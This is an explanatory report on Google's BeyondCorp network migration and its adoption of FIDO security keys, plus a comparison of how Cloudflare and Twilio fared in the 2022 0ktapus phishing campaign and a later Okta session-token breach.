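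It is hard to say whether such an exception counts as approved. The security team had accepted the kind of work and had a record of who was excused, but the employee decided for herself that her work qualified. Gonçalves and colleagues now recommend that the team supporting the work control who is eligible, to reduce the risk of people getting exceptions they do not need, though they do not report how many people did.

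Google also made openings in the unprivileged network for every user. Its engineers called them "MNP holes" after the network's internal name, Managed Non-Privileged. One let corporate devices connect directly to printers, another let engineers make direct SSH connections across corporate networks when they needed to move a lot of data, and a third gave access to the chat servers that reliability engineers use in emergencies.

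All three lasted much longer than Google expected. They were so widely used that it was often hard to find one executive responsible for them. Peck and colleagues wrote in 2017 that Google allowed temporary openings only with a concrete plan to replace them. If the printers and the chat servers had such plans, the plans evidently weren't enough without a deadline and a person who had to meet it.

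Once most of the company had moved, management lost interest in migrating the rest, and the remaining work was underfunded. Google turned off the data analysis that had shown which services people depended on. The number of people with exceptions grew, in groups that ranged from dozens to thousands, and the BeyondCorp team understood less and less about what they needed. Gonçalves and colleagues do not give a total. An abstract of their article describes the difficult remainder as "the last 20%" of the migration, without specifying whether that means people, devices or applications.

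This does not fit easily with some of Google's earlier accounts. In 2019 Tishbi and colleagues advised other companies to win executive support early and keep it, and wrote that Google regularly confirmed that its own leaders still valued the project. Both accounts may be true, because executives can value a security programme but decline to fund its least rewarding part, especially after hearing that the programme has succeeded.

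### How the later programme closed the gaps

The privileged network existed only in Google's offices, which closed in 2020 because of the pandemic. Some of the excepted staff could work by remotely controlling the computers they had left at their desks. For others, the hardest cases, Google fell back on the VPN, even though the project's goal was to let every employee work without one. The VPN was familiar, available worldwide and able to carry almost any kind of traffic.

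Gonçalves and colleagues call the VPN a compromise, because it still grants access based on a network connection, but they argue that it improved on the old office network. Google had some control over which traffic the VPN allowed, and it knew who was responsible for each permitted connection. Removing the old network's general privileges also prevented anyone from building new tools that relied on them. During 2020 and 2021, support teams checked with the security team that the VPN's rules suited their work. Google could then withdraw people's access to the privileged network, as long as they kept using the VPN when they returned to the office.

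For the longer term, Google built a narrower VPN that connects each user only to a set of servers chosen in advance and uses BeyondCorp's access decisions. Malware on a connected laptop could try to reach those servers but not the rest of the internal network. Google also closed the three openings in the unprivileged network. It moved printing to an outside cloud service, built a proxy for SSH, and moved the emergency chat servers to its production infrastructure. Staff could reach the chat servers through the access proxy from trusted machines, and engineers took care that the servers would still work in a disaster.

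Google still had to persuade the excepted groups to adopt the new tools. It formed a team of security engineers, support specialists, reliability engineers and programme managers, which took on one group at a time. The company had turned off its earlier analysis, so the team had to learn from people what they were doing. For each group, it looked for the support team or expert who knew the group's work, agreed on a replacement and tested it with them.

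Users then received a date and instructions, and the change reached them gradually over several days. Anyone could opt out for a limited time, but had to describe the work the change would disrupt and, if possible, name someone who supported that work. The team thereby learned of work it hadn't known about, and often whom to contact about it.

Support teams had deadlines months in advance. Teams that could not meet one could take the matter to more senior managers, and some won extra time. Large groups whose programs had no official support used the same procedure to find a team that would take responsibility for the programs. Gonçalves and colleagues recommend that if no team will, executives either pay for the support or end the work. The programme did not have enough staff to do this for every small group, so it warned users well ahead, offered short consultations and tried to find someone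 who understood the work.

The programme corrected most of what had gone wrong with the earlier exceptions:

| Earlier arrangement | What Gonçalves and colleagues did or recommend |
|---|---|
| Employees chose their own exception from a list | A support team controls who is eligible |
| Temporary exceptions continued for years | Exceptions expire, and lapse early if logs show that nobody uses them |
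| Widely used openings often had no clear executive owner | Each exception has a support team, and disputes go to senior managers |
| Google waited for teams to update their software | A dedicated team helps them migrate by a fixed date |

Gonçalves and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had moved employees away from the privileged network. They still had some VPN users to migrate, about twelve years after Google started to rethink its network.

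### What it means that staff kept the control

BeyondCorp completely replaced the old network for most of Google's staff, but a sizeable minority kept access to the old network for years with the company's permission. BeyondCorp did not control the work they did on that network, and an attacker who took over one of their laptops in the office would have found much the same privileged network as in 2010.

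The exceptions probably also explain part of the apparent lack of workarounds. An engineer with an incompatible program could choose an approved route to a server from a list, so she did not need to build a secret one. This gave Google a record of who was still on the old network, so it could later offer those people an alternative, which it could not have done if they had used hidden relays. But the record became outdated, and for a time Google knew who had an exception without knowing much about why.

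The history therefore supports the explanation that approved exceptions covered the work that did not fit, although they did so for far longer than anyone had intended. It supports just as strongly the explanation that service owners and security teams took on the burden of the change. People moved off the old network while Google paid specialists to find and repair incompatible services. When Google stopped funding that work, the number of exceptions grew, and it fell again only after the company had assembled a new team. Office closures also pushed people off the old network, so this is not a clean experiment. Still, the lack of progress during the unfunded period is better evidence than a record of success alone would have been.

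Lower effort clearly helped with web applications, because employees no longer had to start a VPN when they worked from home. The fixed dates mattered more for people with difficult programs, some of whom had to change how they worked and gained little in return. Saltonstall told Software Engineering Daily's *Google BeyondCorp* (2018) that if a security change hurts everyone's productivity, "they're going to be mad at you" and will get less done. He presented this as one of the downsides of security, and Google was evidently willing to accept some of it to move the last groups.

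The case for enforcement by the server is more mixed. Google put the final block in the network equipment, where engineers could not switch it off from their laptops. But full-time staff may have been able to get around it by selecting an exception, so for them the block was only as strict as the list of exceptions. This arrangement would be a poor fit for people with privileged access to model weights, because one exempt laptop could be enough for a thief to steal them.

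Google had unusual advantages that made the first half of the migration much easier. It had developed most of its internal applications for the web and ran them on a few central systems, so moving a service often required only a change to its entry in DNS, the internet's directory of names. Peck and colleagues call this preference for web applications somewhat unique in the industry. Google's founders also backed the project, and Saltonstall considered their support essential. A company that relies on hundreds of old desktop programs would immediately face the kind of work that Google left until last.

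## Google's move from one-time passcodes to security keys

BeyondCorp's checks start from a sign-in, so they are weaker if an attacker can sign in as an employee. Google's staff originally signed in with a password and a one-time passcode, and a fake sign-in page can relay both. The device check limited the damage, since an attacker's own computer has no certificate from Google, but it did not necessarily protect staff accounts with outside services.

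In 2011 Google began testing stronger ways to sign in, according to *Design for a Changing Landscape* (Kaczorowski, Lunney and colleagues), a chapter of a book by Google engineers. The chapter assumes that even well-prepared staff will sometimes lose an account to a fake page, because sign-in screens can be confusing and people make mistakes. *Security Keys* (Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, 2016), which describes Google's eventual solution, likewise assumes that most users would type their passwords into a convincing copy of a site.

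Several existing technologies could resist phishing, but Lang and colleagues thought each was too awkward. Smart cards needed a reader or special software. Browsers could hold a personal certificate, but users had to choose its type and length, which meant nothing to most people. A phone might have no battery or connection when its owner needed to sign in. Google wanted something that was "brainless" for users and easy for developers to add to a website. It developed a device with Yubico, which makes USB sign-in tokens. Yubico's *Google Case Study* traces the collaboration to the attacks on Google in 2009.

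### How a key signs someone in

A security key creates a separate pair of large numbers for every account. The private key can produce signatures, while the public key can only check them. The device never reveals the private key.

Suppose an engineer registers her security key at her company's sign-in page, login.example.com:

1. The site sends her browser a challenge, a random number that it will not use again.
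2. The browser combines the challenge with details of its connection to the site and computes a hash of the result, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the data. It passes the hash to the security key, along with the site's origin, the web address identity to which the new credential will belong.
3. She touches the security key, which creates a new pair for that origin.
4. The security key returns the public key, a certificate that identifies the type of device, and a key handle, a piece of data that the site will have to present at later sign-ins. It also returns a signature over the origin, the hash, the public key and the handle.
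5. The site checks the signature and stores the public key and the handle with her account.

Her next sign-in goes like this:

1. She types her password, and the site sends her browser a new challenge and the stored handle.
2. The browser adds the origin of the page it has open. Neither she nor the page can substitute another one.
3. The security key checks whether the handle belongs to that origin. If it does not, the device refuses to sign.
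4. If the origin matches, she touches the security key, which increases a counter and produces a signature.
5. The site checks the signature against the stored public key. It also checks that the signature covers the challenge it has just sent and that the counter has gone up. If everything is correct, it lets her in.

The signature s in the fourth step has this form, where k is the private key for her account and h is the hash of the challenge and connection details:

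s = Sign(k; origin, touch, counter, h)

If an attacker records s and sends it again later, the site rejects it because h no longer matches the current challenge. The counter helps the site detect a cloned security key, because if both copies are in use, one of them will eventually send a number lower than one the site has already seen. The counter has 32 bits, which is enough for a signature every second for more than a century.

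A cheap security key has little memory, so in Google's reference design the key handle is the private key, encrypted with a secret that only that device holds. The website stores the handle and the device decrypts it at each sign-in, so one security key can serve any number of accounts. Each account has a different key pair, so two websites cannot compare their records to discover that they share a customer.

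This arrangement also protects against the kind of theft that RSA suffered. A one-time passcode works because the site and the token both calculate it from a secret they share. ImperialViolet's *Security Keys* (2018) points out that each site normally has its own secrets, so a theft from one does not expose accounts at the others. The theft does expose accounts at the site where the secrets were stolen. With security keys, the site stores public keys instead, and a thief who copies them cannot use them to sign in anywhere.

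### A false site with a nearly identical name

An attacker registers login.examp1e.com, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, and puts a copy of the company's sign-in page there. The engineer follows a link from an email, does not notice the digit, and types her password. The attacker's server enters it on the real site, which replies with a challenge and her key handle instead of a request for a passcode.

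The attacker's page passes the challenge and the handle to the engineer's browser and prompts her to touch her security key. The browser reports the origin as login.examp1e.com, but the handle belongs to login.example.com, so the key does not sign. It returns the same error it would for a handle from somebody else's device, so the attacker cannot tell from the error that the handle is hers. The attacker has no signature to relay, even though the engineer believed the page and was willing to touch her key.

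If the attacker registered the security key at the false site, the device would create a new key pair and sign with it, but the real site would reject the signature because it has no record of that public key. The attacker also could not obtain a signature for the false origin and then edit the origin, because the signature would no longer match the data.

A more powerful attacker might control the network and have a forged certificate for the site's real address. The user's browser would then report the true origin, so the origin check alone would not stop the attack. Lang and colleagues therefore had the browser include an identifier for its encrypted connection where possible. If the attacker holds one connection to the user and another to the site, the identifiers differ and the site can abort the sign-in.

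A user fooled by a false page has still given away her password, and the attacker can try it at any service that does not ask for a security key. If the real site accepts a passcode from people who have left their keys at home, he can also use the false page to tell her that her key isn't working and ask for a code. A company gets the full benefit of security keys only when it stops accepting passcodes. Google did this for its own staff, and in October 2017 it offered outsiders the same option through its Advanced Protection Program, which Yubico describes as a service for journalists, campaign teams and others at high risk.

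Malicious software on the engineer's own laptop could still get around the security key. The key relies on the browser to report the origin correctly, and software that controls the laptop could report a false one. The software would still need her to touch the key, but it could wait until she expected to do so. It could also copy the session token after a genuine sign-in, which the key does not prevent.

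### What the touch and the certificate prove

Lang and colleagues call the touch a "test of user presence". It shows that a person is at the computer but does not identify them, since the device does not read fingerprints. Most models have a touch sensor or a button. One has neither and works only briefly after being plugged in, so its owner has to reinsert it for every use. A remote attacker's software therefore cannot produce signatures unless someone touches or reinserts the security key, even if the key is always in the laptop.

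Websites can ask for a new touch of the security key before a sensitive action, such as a payment of more than $1,000. The key has no screen, so the user cannot see what she is approving, and malware could show her one payment and submit another. But the malware would need a touch for each fraudulent payment, which slows the attacker down and gives the user a chance to notice.

A security key presents a certificate, called its attestation, at registration. According to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that maintains the standard, a site can use the attestation to identify the class of device and accept or refuse it. Manufacturers can build the same protocol into a phone or a computer, even purely in software, so an employer who wants dedicated hardware can refuse everything else. The employer can also refuse a key model that turns out to have a flaw.

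If every security key had its own attestation certificate, two websites could compare certificates and recognise the same person. Lang and colleagues recommended that manufacturers give the same certificate to a whole batch of keys. A site can then identify the batch but not the individual key, and it can still revoke a faulty batch. Cryptographers had more elegant methods that needed no shared certificate, but one of them took about 16.5 seconds on a cheap chip, and Google's target for the whole registration was around one second.

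### From U2F to passkeys

FIDO Alliance (2014) published the protocol in October of that year as Universal 2nd Factor, or U2F. U2F kept the password and added a second factor, meaning another proof of identity. The alliance suggested that sites could then shorten the password to a four-digit PIN.

FIDO2, the successor to U2F, made it possible to remove the password. Its WebAuthn standard, which the FIDO Alliance developed with the World Wide Web Consortium, defines how a website requests a credential through a browser. Its Client to Authenticator Protocol defines how the browser communicates with a security key. The key can check a PIN or fingerprint before it signs, so it can confirm that the right person is present as well as that someone is. FIDO Alliance (2019) described support for WebAuthn in version 70 of Chrome, Google's browser, as the basis for sign-in without passwords.

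A passkey is a credential of this kind, stored in a security key or in a phone, computer or password manager. Google enabled passkeys for its public accounts in 2023. They keep the essential protection, because the browser still supplies the origin and the credential works only for that origin. In Google's data on its public users, reported by Android Police, signing in took an average of 14.9 seconds with a passkey and 30.4 seconds with a password.

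Many password managers copy passkeys between a user's devices so that someone who loses a phone can still get into their accounts. The private key then exists in several places, and an attacker who takes over the password manager may be able to copy it too. For a photo-sharing account, easy recovery is worth that risk. A company that protects something more valuable can use attestation to require hardware that never releases the private key.

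### How Google replaced the passcodes

Google started handing out security keys in 2013 and at first made them optional. Many people volunteered because they no longer had to type a code from a phone or use a separate passcode device, according to Kaczorowski and colleagues. Staff could collect a key from the walk-in support desk at any office and register it themselves on a website. They could register several, so losing one would not lock them out. Distribution was harder for Google, which needed lawyers to deal with export and import rules in different countries.

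Staff had to confirm their identity with a one-time passcode before registering their first security key. Google had little choice, but until an employee registered a key, an attacker who had phished both the employee's password and a current code might have been able to register one instead. Kaczorowski and colleagues do not report that this happened.

The applications were harder to change than the users. In 2013, many applications did not support security keys. Google first adapted those staff used every day, such as the code review tool and internal dashboards, and asked outside vendors to add support to their products. One central service generated all the company's passcodes, so the project team could see which applications still requested them and decide which to convert next.

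In 2015 Google started to phase out one-time passcodes. It sent a reminder to anyone who used one, and later blocked sign-ins with them. A few tasks, such as setting up a new phone, still needed a code, so Google built a web page that generated one. Employees had to use their security keys to open the page. Kaczorowski and colleagues write that Google completed the rollout that year.

The web page for generating codes was a better exception than the ones in the network migration, which let people carry on as before for years. Employees had to prove their identity each time they used the page, and it took slightly longer than signing in with a security key, so nobody had a reason to use it for convenience. An employee could still have been phished by typing a code into a fake page, but she would rarely have needed to generate one.

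Google required security keys for SSH connections to remote machines as well as for its central web sign-in, according to *Becoming Unphishable* (Dasher, 2017), a talk by a member of Google's authentication team. Engineers therefore could not avoid the keys by working from a command line.

### What Google measured

Lang and colleagues studied a deployment of security keys to more than 50,000 employees. Two Yubico models took 192 milliseconds to produce a signature, and a model from another manufacturer took 660. Registration took about 0.4 seconds on the Yubico models and 1.2 seconds on the other. These times are all short compared with the time a person needs to find the key and touch it, so a company gains little by choosing a key with a faster chip.

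They then timed how long employees took to sign in, including entering the password, during an arbitrary two-day period. Employees with security keys were much faster than employees with passcodes. In a separate comparison over several days in 2016, Google's public users also presented a security key faster than a code from a text message or an app.

Reports differ on how much faster security keys are, partly because they use different comparisons. CyberScoop's *After study, Google gives keysticks two thumbs up* covered a longer version of the study and reported a time saving of nearly two-thirds compared with text messages. Yubico's *Google publishes two-year study on use of FIDO U2F Security Keys* gives the same figure, but the company's case study gives nearly 50%.

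| Account | Security keys compared with | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues, employees | Passcodes, mostly from a USB device | Markedly faster |
| Lang and colleagues, public users | Codes by text message or app | Faster than both |
| CyberScoop | Codes by text message | Nearly two-thirds less time |
| Yubico, summary of the study | Codes by text message | Nearly two-thirds less time |
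| Yubico, case study | Codes by text message | Nearly 50% less time |
| Yubico, case study | Google Authenticator, a phone app | Nearly four times as fast |

The larger time savings may not apply to most of Google's employees, because few of them had been waiting for text messages. Their usual passcode device already plugged into a USB port. There is good evidence that security keys saved time, but how much is uncertain.

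If security keys save 50,000 people ten seconds each per working day, they save about 30,600 hours in total over 220 working days. Google bought roughly two keys per employee, one for each computer, at a unit cost similar to that of the old devices. This raised its hardware spending, but Lang and colleagues judged the extra cost worthwhile. A basic key cost $20 in shops in 2018. At that price, 100,000 keys, two for each person, would cost $2 million, or about $65 per hour saved in the first year. The cost per hour would be lower over several years, and a large buyer would probably pay less for each key.

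Sign-ins also became more reliable. In the period studied, 3% of passcode sign-ins failed, against none with security keys. An employee who signed in with a passcode once each working day would have had six or seven failures a year. Lang and colleagues do not define a failure, and the zero can't mean that no device ever gave trouble, since Kaczorowski and colleagues mention security keys with outdated firmware. If an employee gave up on a faulty key and used a passcode instead, the sign-in might have been logged as a successful passcode sign-in. The difference is still large, because people can mistype a passcode or submit it too late, while a security key only needs a touch.

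### How to read the support figures

Google also counted requests for help between mid-2014 and late 2015. Passcodes caused more of them than security keys did throughout, although requests about security keys rose slightly as more people received them. Lang and colleagues add that the support organisation expected to save thousands of hours a year.

The comparison divides both counts by the total number of employees, not by the number using each method. Suppose that 10,000 of 50,000 employees use security keys, the rest use passcodes, and each method causes one request per 100 users a month. Security keys will cause 100 requests and passcodes 400. Passcodes will seem to cause four times as much trouble, though the two methods are equally reliable. The early part of the comparison is therefore weak evidence.

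By the end of the period the position had reversed, and the vast majority of staff used security keys. If 90% of employees had switched and passcodes still produced more support requests, the remaining passcode users must have needed help, on average, more than nine times as often as security key users. Some of those requests may have been caused by the migration rather than by faults in the passcodes. The people who switched last probably had the most awkward applications, and Google was blocking passcodes during 2015, so someone whose code had just stopped working might well have called the helpdesk.

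Yubico, which sells the keys, reports a 92% reduction in support incidents in its case study but doesn't explain how Google calculated the figure. There is better evidence for the more modest claim that security keys didn't overwhelm the helpdesk. Lang and colleagues reported the slight rise during the rollout and left a gap in their graph where data on security keys were missing.

Google did not assign employees to passcodes or security keys at random. The first users were volunteers, who may have been more skilled or more enthusiastic than their colleagues. People who sign in often also contributed more to a two-day sample, and Lang and colleagues acknowledge that these people would be the most practised. This could make both methods look faster than they are for a beginner, and its effect on the difference between them is unclear. Lang and colleagues also built the system they were evaluating.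 As evidence of user satisfaction, they cite many unsolicited compliments, which are weaker evidence than a survey because people who disliked the devices had less reason to write to the team that made them.

### The tiny key in the laptop

Most of Google's staff already had a USB passcode device very similar to a security key, so the change was smaller for them than it might be for employees elsewhere who use phone codes. The older device acted as a keyboard. The user clicked on a box in the sign-in form, touched the device to make it type a code, and then pressed Enter. With a security key, the browser passes the signature straight to the page, which can submit the form by itself, so the user doesn't need to click on the box or press Enter.

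Most employees also received a tiny security key that could stay in the USB port, so they did not have to search a bag for it or plug it in. Lang and colleagues offer this as one reason for the faster sign-ins, but they do not separate its effect from that of the protocol. To separate the two, Google would have had to compare small and full-size security keys with small and full-size passcode devices.

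My guess would be the wrong basis for a purchasing decision here, but simple arithmetic suggests that the size matters a lot.

Clicking a box and pressing Enter takes perhaps two seconds, while finding a device in a bag and plugging it in could easily take ten. A company that issues only keyring models may therefore benefit much less. Extra steps on the device can also use up the time saved. In a five-week field study with 34 employees of an IT company, Lassak, Lindemann and Kowalewski found that security keys with a PIN were not significantly faster than passwords with passcodes.

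Keeping the security key in the laptop is convenient, but anyone who steals the laptop gets the key too. The thief can touch the key himself, since it responds to any finger. He still needs the employee's password, and he has to get past the laptop's lock screen and disk encryption. If the employee reports the theft, Google can stop trusting the laptop and cancel the key. If the thief already knows her password, perhaps because he watched her type it, the key adds no protection.

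Leaving the security key in the laptop's port was probably a good trade-off for most of Google's staff. It doesn't help a phisher in another country, and far more people can send a deceptive email than can steal a particular laptop. Theft is a more serious risk for someone with privileged access to model weights, because a burglar might target her laptop. She could use a security key that checks a fingerprint or PIN, or keep a separate key away from the laptop for the most sensitive actions. Either would take her longer, and the evidence that Google's staff liked their security keys comes mostly from people who did neither.

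### No phished employees among 85,000

The best-known evidence for security keys is a statement that Google made to a journalist. KrebsOnSecurity (2018) reported in July that nobody had successfully phished any of Google's more than 85,000 employees on their work accounts since early 2017, when the company began to require security keys. Google's spokesperson made a slightly narrower claim, that there had been "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" since the company implemented them.

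The two versions cover different things, because account takeover is only one result of phishing. An employee who opens an infected attachment or pays a false invoice has also fallen for a deceptive message, even if no one takes over her account. Security keys do not prevent either mistake. The phrase "reported or confirmed" also leaves out any takeover that Google did not detect.

The dates are also unclear. Kaczorowski and colleagues put the end of the rollout in 2015, and Lang and colleagues show that most staff had switched by late that year. KrebsOnSecurity reports that employees used codes from the Google Authenticator app until 2017, whereas Lang and colleagues name a USB device as the main source of codes. Google may have tightened the requirement in 2017, for example by removing remaining exceptions, but these sources do not explain the difference in dates. The starting point matters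 because any record looks clean if it begins just after the last failure, though there is no sign that Google chose the date for this reason.

The record is more impressive the more often attackers had succeeded before, but Google has not disclosed how often they did. If a company suffers an average of λ takeovers a year, and they occur independently, the chance of none in t years is e^(−λt). Over the year and a half or so from early 2017 to July 2018, a company that normally had one takeover every two years would have a 47% chance of having none, even if its new control did nothing. At two a year the chance falls to 5%, and at ten it is negligible. Google probably had more than two a year under passcodes, though this is inferred from its size (more than 85,000 employees) and the value of its network.

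Even if the improvement was real, security keys would not account for all of it. BeyondCorp's device checks were in force during the same period and would have kept an attacker's own computer out of most internal applications. Google's filters for suspicious email and sign-ins may also have helped.

The claim is believable mainly because of how the protocol works. When a fake page requests a signature, the security key doesn't provide one, even if the employee isn't paying attention. Lang and colleagues acknowledged that they could measure this benefit only "in terms of what did not happen". The 2018 statement is consistent with the security keys working as designed, and a report of repeated takeovers would have been alarming. But the statement can't establish how many attacks the keys stopped.

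Google also had a commercial interest in promoting security keys. It announced its own model, the Titan Security Key, in the week of the article, CyberScoop reported. When readers questioned the timing, the journalist, Brian Krebs, replied that Google had told him almost two months earlier and that he had put the story aside for bigger ones. This makes a coordinated launch less likely.

Google does not seem to have published an updated figure since. The FIDO Alliance repeated the claim in its 2019 case study, and its web page *Google*, which also mentions events of 2023, still refers to 85,000 employees and gives no end date. The original statement covers only the period up to July 2018, but readers of that page could easily take it for a record of many years.

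### Why staff took up the keys

Security keys are the clearest case at Google of a control that spread because it was easier than the one it replaced. Many employees chose them before they had to, so a mandate alone does not explain their spread. The keys also removed the need to type codes and checked web addresses automatically, so employees did not have to be more careful and got back some of their compliance budget.

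The keys' ease of use was not enough to get everyone to switch. Google had to send reminders and eventually block passcodes, two years after the first volunteers started using keys. It could do this because it controlled both the central service that produced the codes and the sign-in page that accepted them, so an engineer who preferred her old device could not keep using it by changing something on her laptop. The block mattered for security even if only a few people would not have switched without it, because an attacker can use any sign-in method the site still accepts.

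The project team's specialists again took on much of the work by converting applications, negotiating with vendors and staffing the support desks. Most employees only had to collect a device and register it. The code generator covered the few tasks that still needed passcodes. This supports the explanation that approved exceptions helped, but they played a much smaller part than in the network migration because little needed an exception once Google had adapted the main applications.

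Google helped design the security key, wrote roughly 8,000 lines of code to support it in its own browser, and controlled its own sign-in system. Few companies could have done that in 2013, but most no longer need to, because the standards are open, several manufacturers sell security keys, and the major browsers support them. A company that adopts them today still has to find every application that accepts a passcode and get the application's owner or vendor to change it, which took Google about two years.

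## Twilio and Cloudflare under the same phishing campaign

Google could report only that it knew of no account takeovers. A phishing campaign in the summer of 2022 provided better evidence, because the attackers deceived staff at companies with and without security keys, and several of those companies described what happened next. The attackers reached customer data at Twilio, whose software lets other companies send text messages and make phone calls, but failed to get into the systems of Cloudflare, which runs a network that delivers and protects websites.

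### A simple trick, used on more than a hundred companies

The attackers sent employees text messages about an expired password or a changed work schedule, with a link to a copy of their employer's sign-in page. Many of the targeted companies used Okta, which handles staff sign-ins for other companies, so one page design worked on all of them with small changes. The fake page forwarded the employee's username, password and one-time passcode to a channel on the messaging app Telegram.

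Group-IB, the security firm that named the campaign 0ktapus, found that the phishing pages were static, so an attacker probably had to watch the channel and use each code before it expired. It suspected the attackers were inexperienced. After taking the code, the page made the browser download a remote-control program for computers, although the victims had received the link on their phones.

In *0ktapus campaign*, Group-IB counted 169 phishing domains, 9,931 stolen credentials and 5,441 records with passcodes from a campaign active since at least March 2022. It identified 136 victim organisations, 114 of them in the United States. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) also examined the data from the Telegram channel and found hundreds of hostile replies, the first with the username "havefuninjail", so the number of real credentials may be somewhat lower than Group-IB's total.

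### How Cloudflare came to require security keys

Cloudflare used to rely on a VPN that required a password and a one-time passcode, and few of the applications behind it had a second check of their own. In late 2018 Cloudflare handed out security keys at a company-wide event, where staff registered and tried them in a short workshop. It now gives each employee two, a tiny one that stays in the laptop and a larger one that also works with a phone.

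The keys were optional at first because some applications did not support them. According to a FIDO Alliance case study, Cloudflare also worried about lost keys and locked accounts, and its staff were used to their passcode apps. Meanwhile, Cloudflare moved its internal applications from the VPN to its own access proxy, which it also sells. The proxy could require a security key for one application without requiring one for the others.

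Cloudflare first required security keys on a single service, on 29 July 2020. Anyone who signed in without a key saw a message telling them to try again and touch their key. Use of the keys rose steeply over the next two months, so many people had evidently still been using passcodes after more than a year and a half in which keys were optional. The FIDO Alliance instead says the requirement began on 20 July, with three sensitive sites. Derek Pitts, Cloudflare's director of enterprise security, told the alliance that this selective enforcement was "one of the biggest forcing functions" in the project.

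In February 2021, Cloudflare employees reported phone calls from someone who claimed to work in the company's IT department. Cloudflare responded by switching off every second factor except security keys. By 2022, more than 600 internal sites required a security key, as did SSH connections to its servers. People who lose their keys go through an offline recovery process and then sign in by another method, so passcodes have not disappeared entirely.

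Cloudflare thus followed much the same course as Google, from volunteers to a block, and it also had the backing of its chief executive.

### Forty-eight minutes at Cloudflare

The attackers registered the web address cloudflare-okta.com at 22:13 UTC on 20 July 2022. According to Cloudflare (2022), they began sending texts about 36 minutes later and reached at least 76 employees in under a minute, along with some employees' relatives. Cloudflare monitors new web addresses that contain its name, but this one was too new to appear in the public listings.

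Employees started reporting the messages at 22:50. Within two minutes the security team had confirmed that company devices could not open the false site, and at 22:58 it warned all staff. The hosting provider took the site down at 23:26, and the team had reset the exposed passwords by 23:37, 48 minutes after the first texts.

By then three employees had entered their usernames and passwords. The attackers tried these credentials on the real sign-in page. According to Cloudflare's logs, the passwords were correct, but the attempts failed because the attackers could not supply the second factor. The employees had no passcode to give away, and their security keys would not have produced a usable signature for the fake page.

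Cloudflare did not reprimand the three employees. It encourages staff to report anything odd, even though more than 90% of reports turn out to be harmless. This policy probably helped the warnings arrive so quickly.

### Three weeks at Twilio

On 29 June 2022, a caller persuaded a Twilio employee to hand over credentials and used them to see some customers' contact details. Twilio removed the intruder within 12 hours and later concluded that the same group was probably responsible for the phishing texts that followed.

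According to Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022), the attackers sent hundreds of messages to current and former employees in mid-July. Twilio admits that "some employees" entered their credentials but gives no number. KrebsOnSecurity found in the intercepted data that at least four employees had responded to messages sent on 27 July, 2 August and 7 August. Twilio became aware of the intrusion on 4 August and last saw unauthorised activity on 9 August.

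The intruders used Twilio's internal administrative tools to look up customer data. Twilio first counted about 125 affected customers, then 163, and finally 209 out of more than 270,000. The intruders also added their own devices to the accounts of 93 people who used Authy, Twilio's passcode app. Twilio found no evidence that the intruders had taken customers' passwords or the keys that customers' software uses to connect to Twilio.

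Those are small numbers for a company of Twilio's size, but Twilio delivers other companies' sign-in codes, so the breach also harmed users of other services. Signal's *Twilio Incident* explains that the intruders could see the phone numbers or verification codes of about 1,900 Signal users. They searched for three of those numbers, and one of the three users reported that someone had re-registered their account. That person could send and receive messages from the number but could not read old ones.

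Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine* describes a cleverer use of the same access. The intruders entered passwords they had stolen earlier, which made Okta text login codes through Twilio, and then looked for the codes in Twilio's console. They searched for 38 phone numbers, nearly all linked to one organisation. An employee there could have lost her account without typing a code into a phishing page.

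| | Cloudflare | Twilio |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | At least 76 employees, in one wave | Hundreds of messages to current and former staff, in several waves |
| Staff who entered credentials | Three | At least four |
| Second factor | Security key | Not disclosed |
| What the attackers reached | No systems | Internal tools and customer data |
| Customers affected | None | 209, plus 93 Authy users |

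### How good a natural experiment it was

The same attackers used similar messages and pages against both companies within a few weeks and fooled people at both. Nothing suggests that Cloudflare's staff were better at spotting a fake page. The two attacks are about as close to a controlled comparison as security incidents usually come, though the comparison is imperfect.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that Twilio never states which second factor its staff used. It was very probably a passcode or something else an attacker could obtain by deception, because the fake login pages collected passcodes, Twilio acknowledges that the attackers' methods matched those in the wider campaign, and it later gave security keys to all employees. But it is still an inference that Twilio was breached because its codes could be relayed.

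Twilio also faced more attempts, and the attackers may have learned something useful from the June call. Cloudflare's quick response may also help explain the different outcomes, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the attackers had minutes at most to use a passcode and Cloudflare took 48 minutes to finish resetting passwords. Without security keys, Cloudflare would probably have had a short break-in instead of none. Even a short break-in can do damage, as Twilio's did in June.

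Each company wrote its own account, and Cloudflare used its post to promote the products it credits with stopping the attack. The intercepted data independently confirm that at least three Cloudflare employees responded to the phishing, but only Cloudflare has the logs of the failed sign-ins.

Those logs are better evidence than the comparison with Twilio, which depends more on how similar the two companies were. They show that attackers with correct passwords failed at the one step that needed a security key. Five Twitter employees also gave away their credentials on 16 June 2022, but Twitter told KrebsOnSecurity that its security key requirement had kept the phishers from using them. The attackers also targeted Okta itself without getting in, which Okta attributes to "strong authentication policies" that it does not describe.

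A proper test would need a list of all 136 organisations, showing which second factor each used and whether the attackers got in. Nobody seems to have published such a list, and a company that withstood the attack has more reason to talk about it than one that required security keys and was breached anyway.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) covers 0ktapus among other groups. The Board recommended phishing-resistant, FIDO-type sign-in, but it also found that organisations using "application or token-based" methods were especially resilient. This is surprising, since an attacker can relay an app's passcode like any other. The likely reason is that in several of the attacks the Board studied, the attackers hijacked an employee's phone number to receive their texts, which does not work against an app.

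The Board blamed workflow and usability problems for the slow adoption of stronger methods. Meanwhile, attackers have kept using text messages. Since July 2026, Okta has observed campaigns in which the fake page relays traffic to the real site and steals the session token along with the credentials.

### The credentials that needed no touch

Cloudflare's next serious intrusion began with a stolen session token. In October 2023 attackers broke into Okta's customer support system and took the token from a support ticket that a Cloudflare employee had created. Because the token belonged to a session that was already open, they did not need to phish anyone or use a security key. They used the token to enter Cloudflare's Okta account with administrative privileges and compromised two employee accounts there.

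Cloudflare detected the Okta compromise more than 24 hours before Okta notified it. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) wrote in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that the company had contained the incident before the attackers could establish lasting access. They were wrong, though they probably did not know it. The breach had exposed thousands of credentials, and Cloudflare had failed to replace four of them: one service token and three service accounts. Okta had told customers on 19 October to replace their credentials, according to CRN's *Cloudflare Discloses ‘Limited’ Impact From Okta Breach*.

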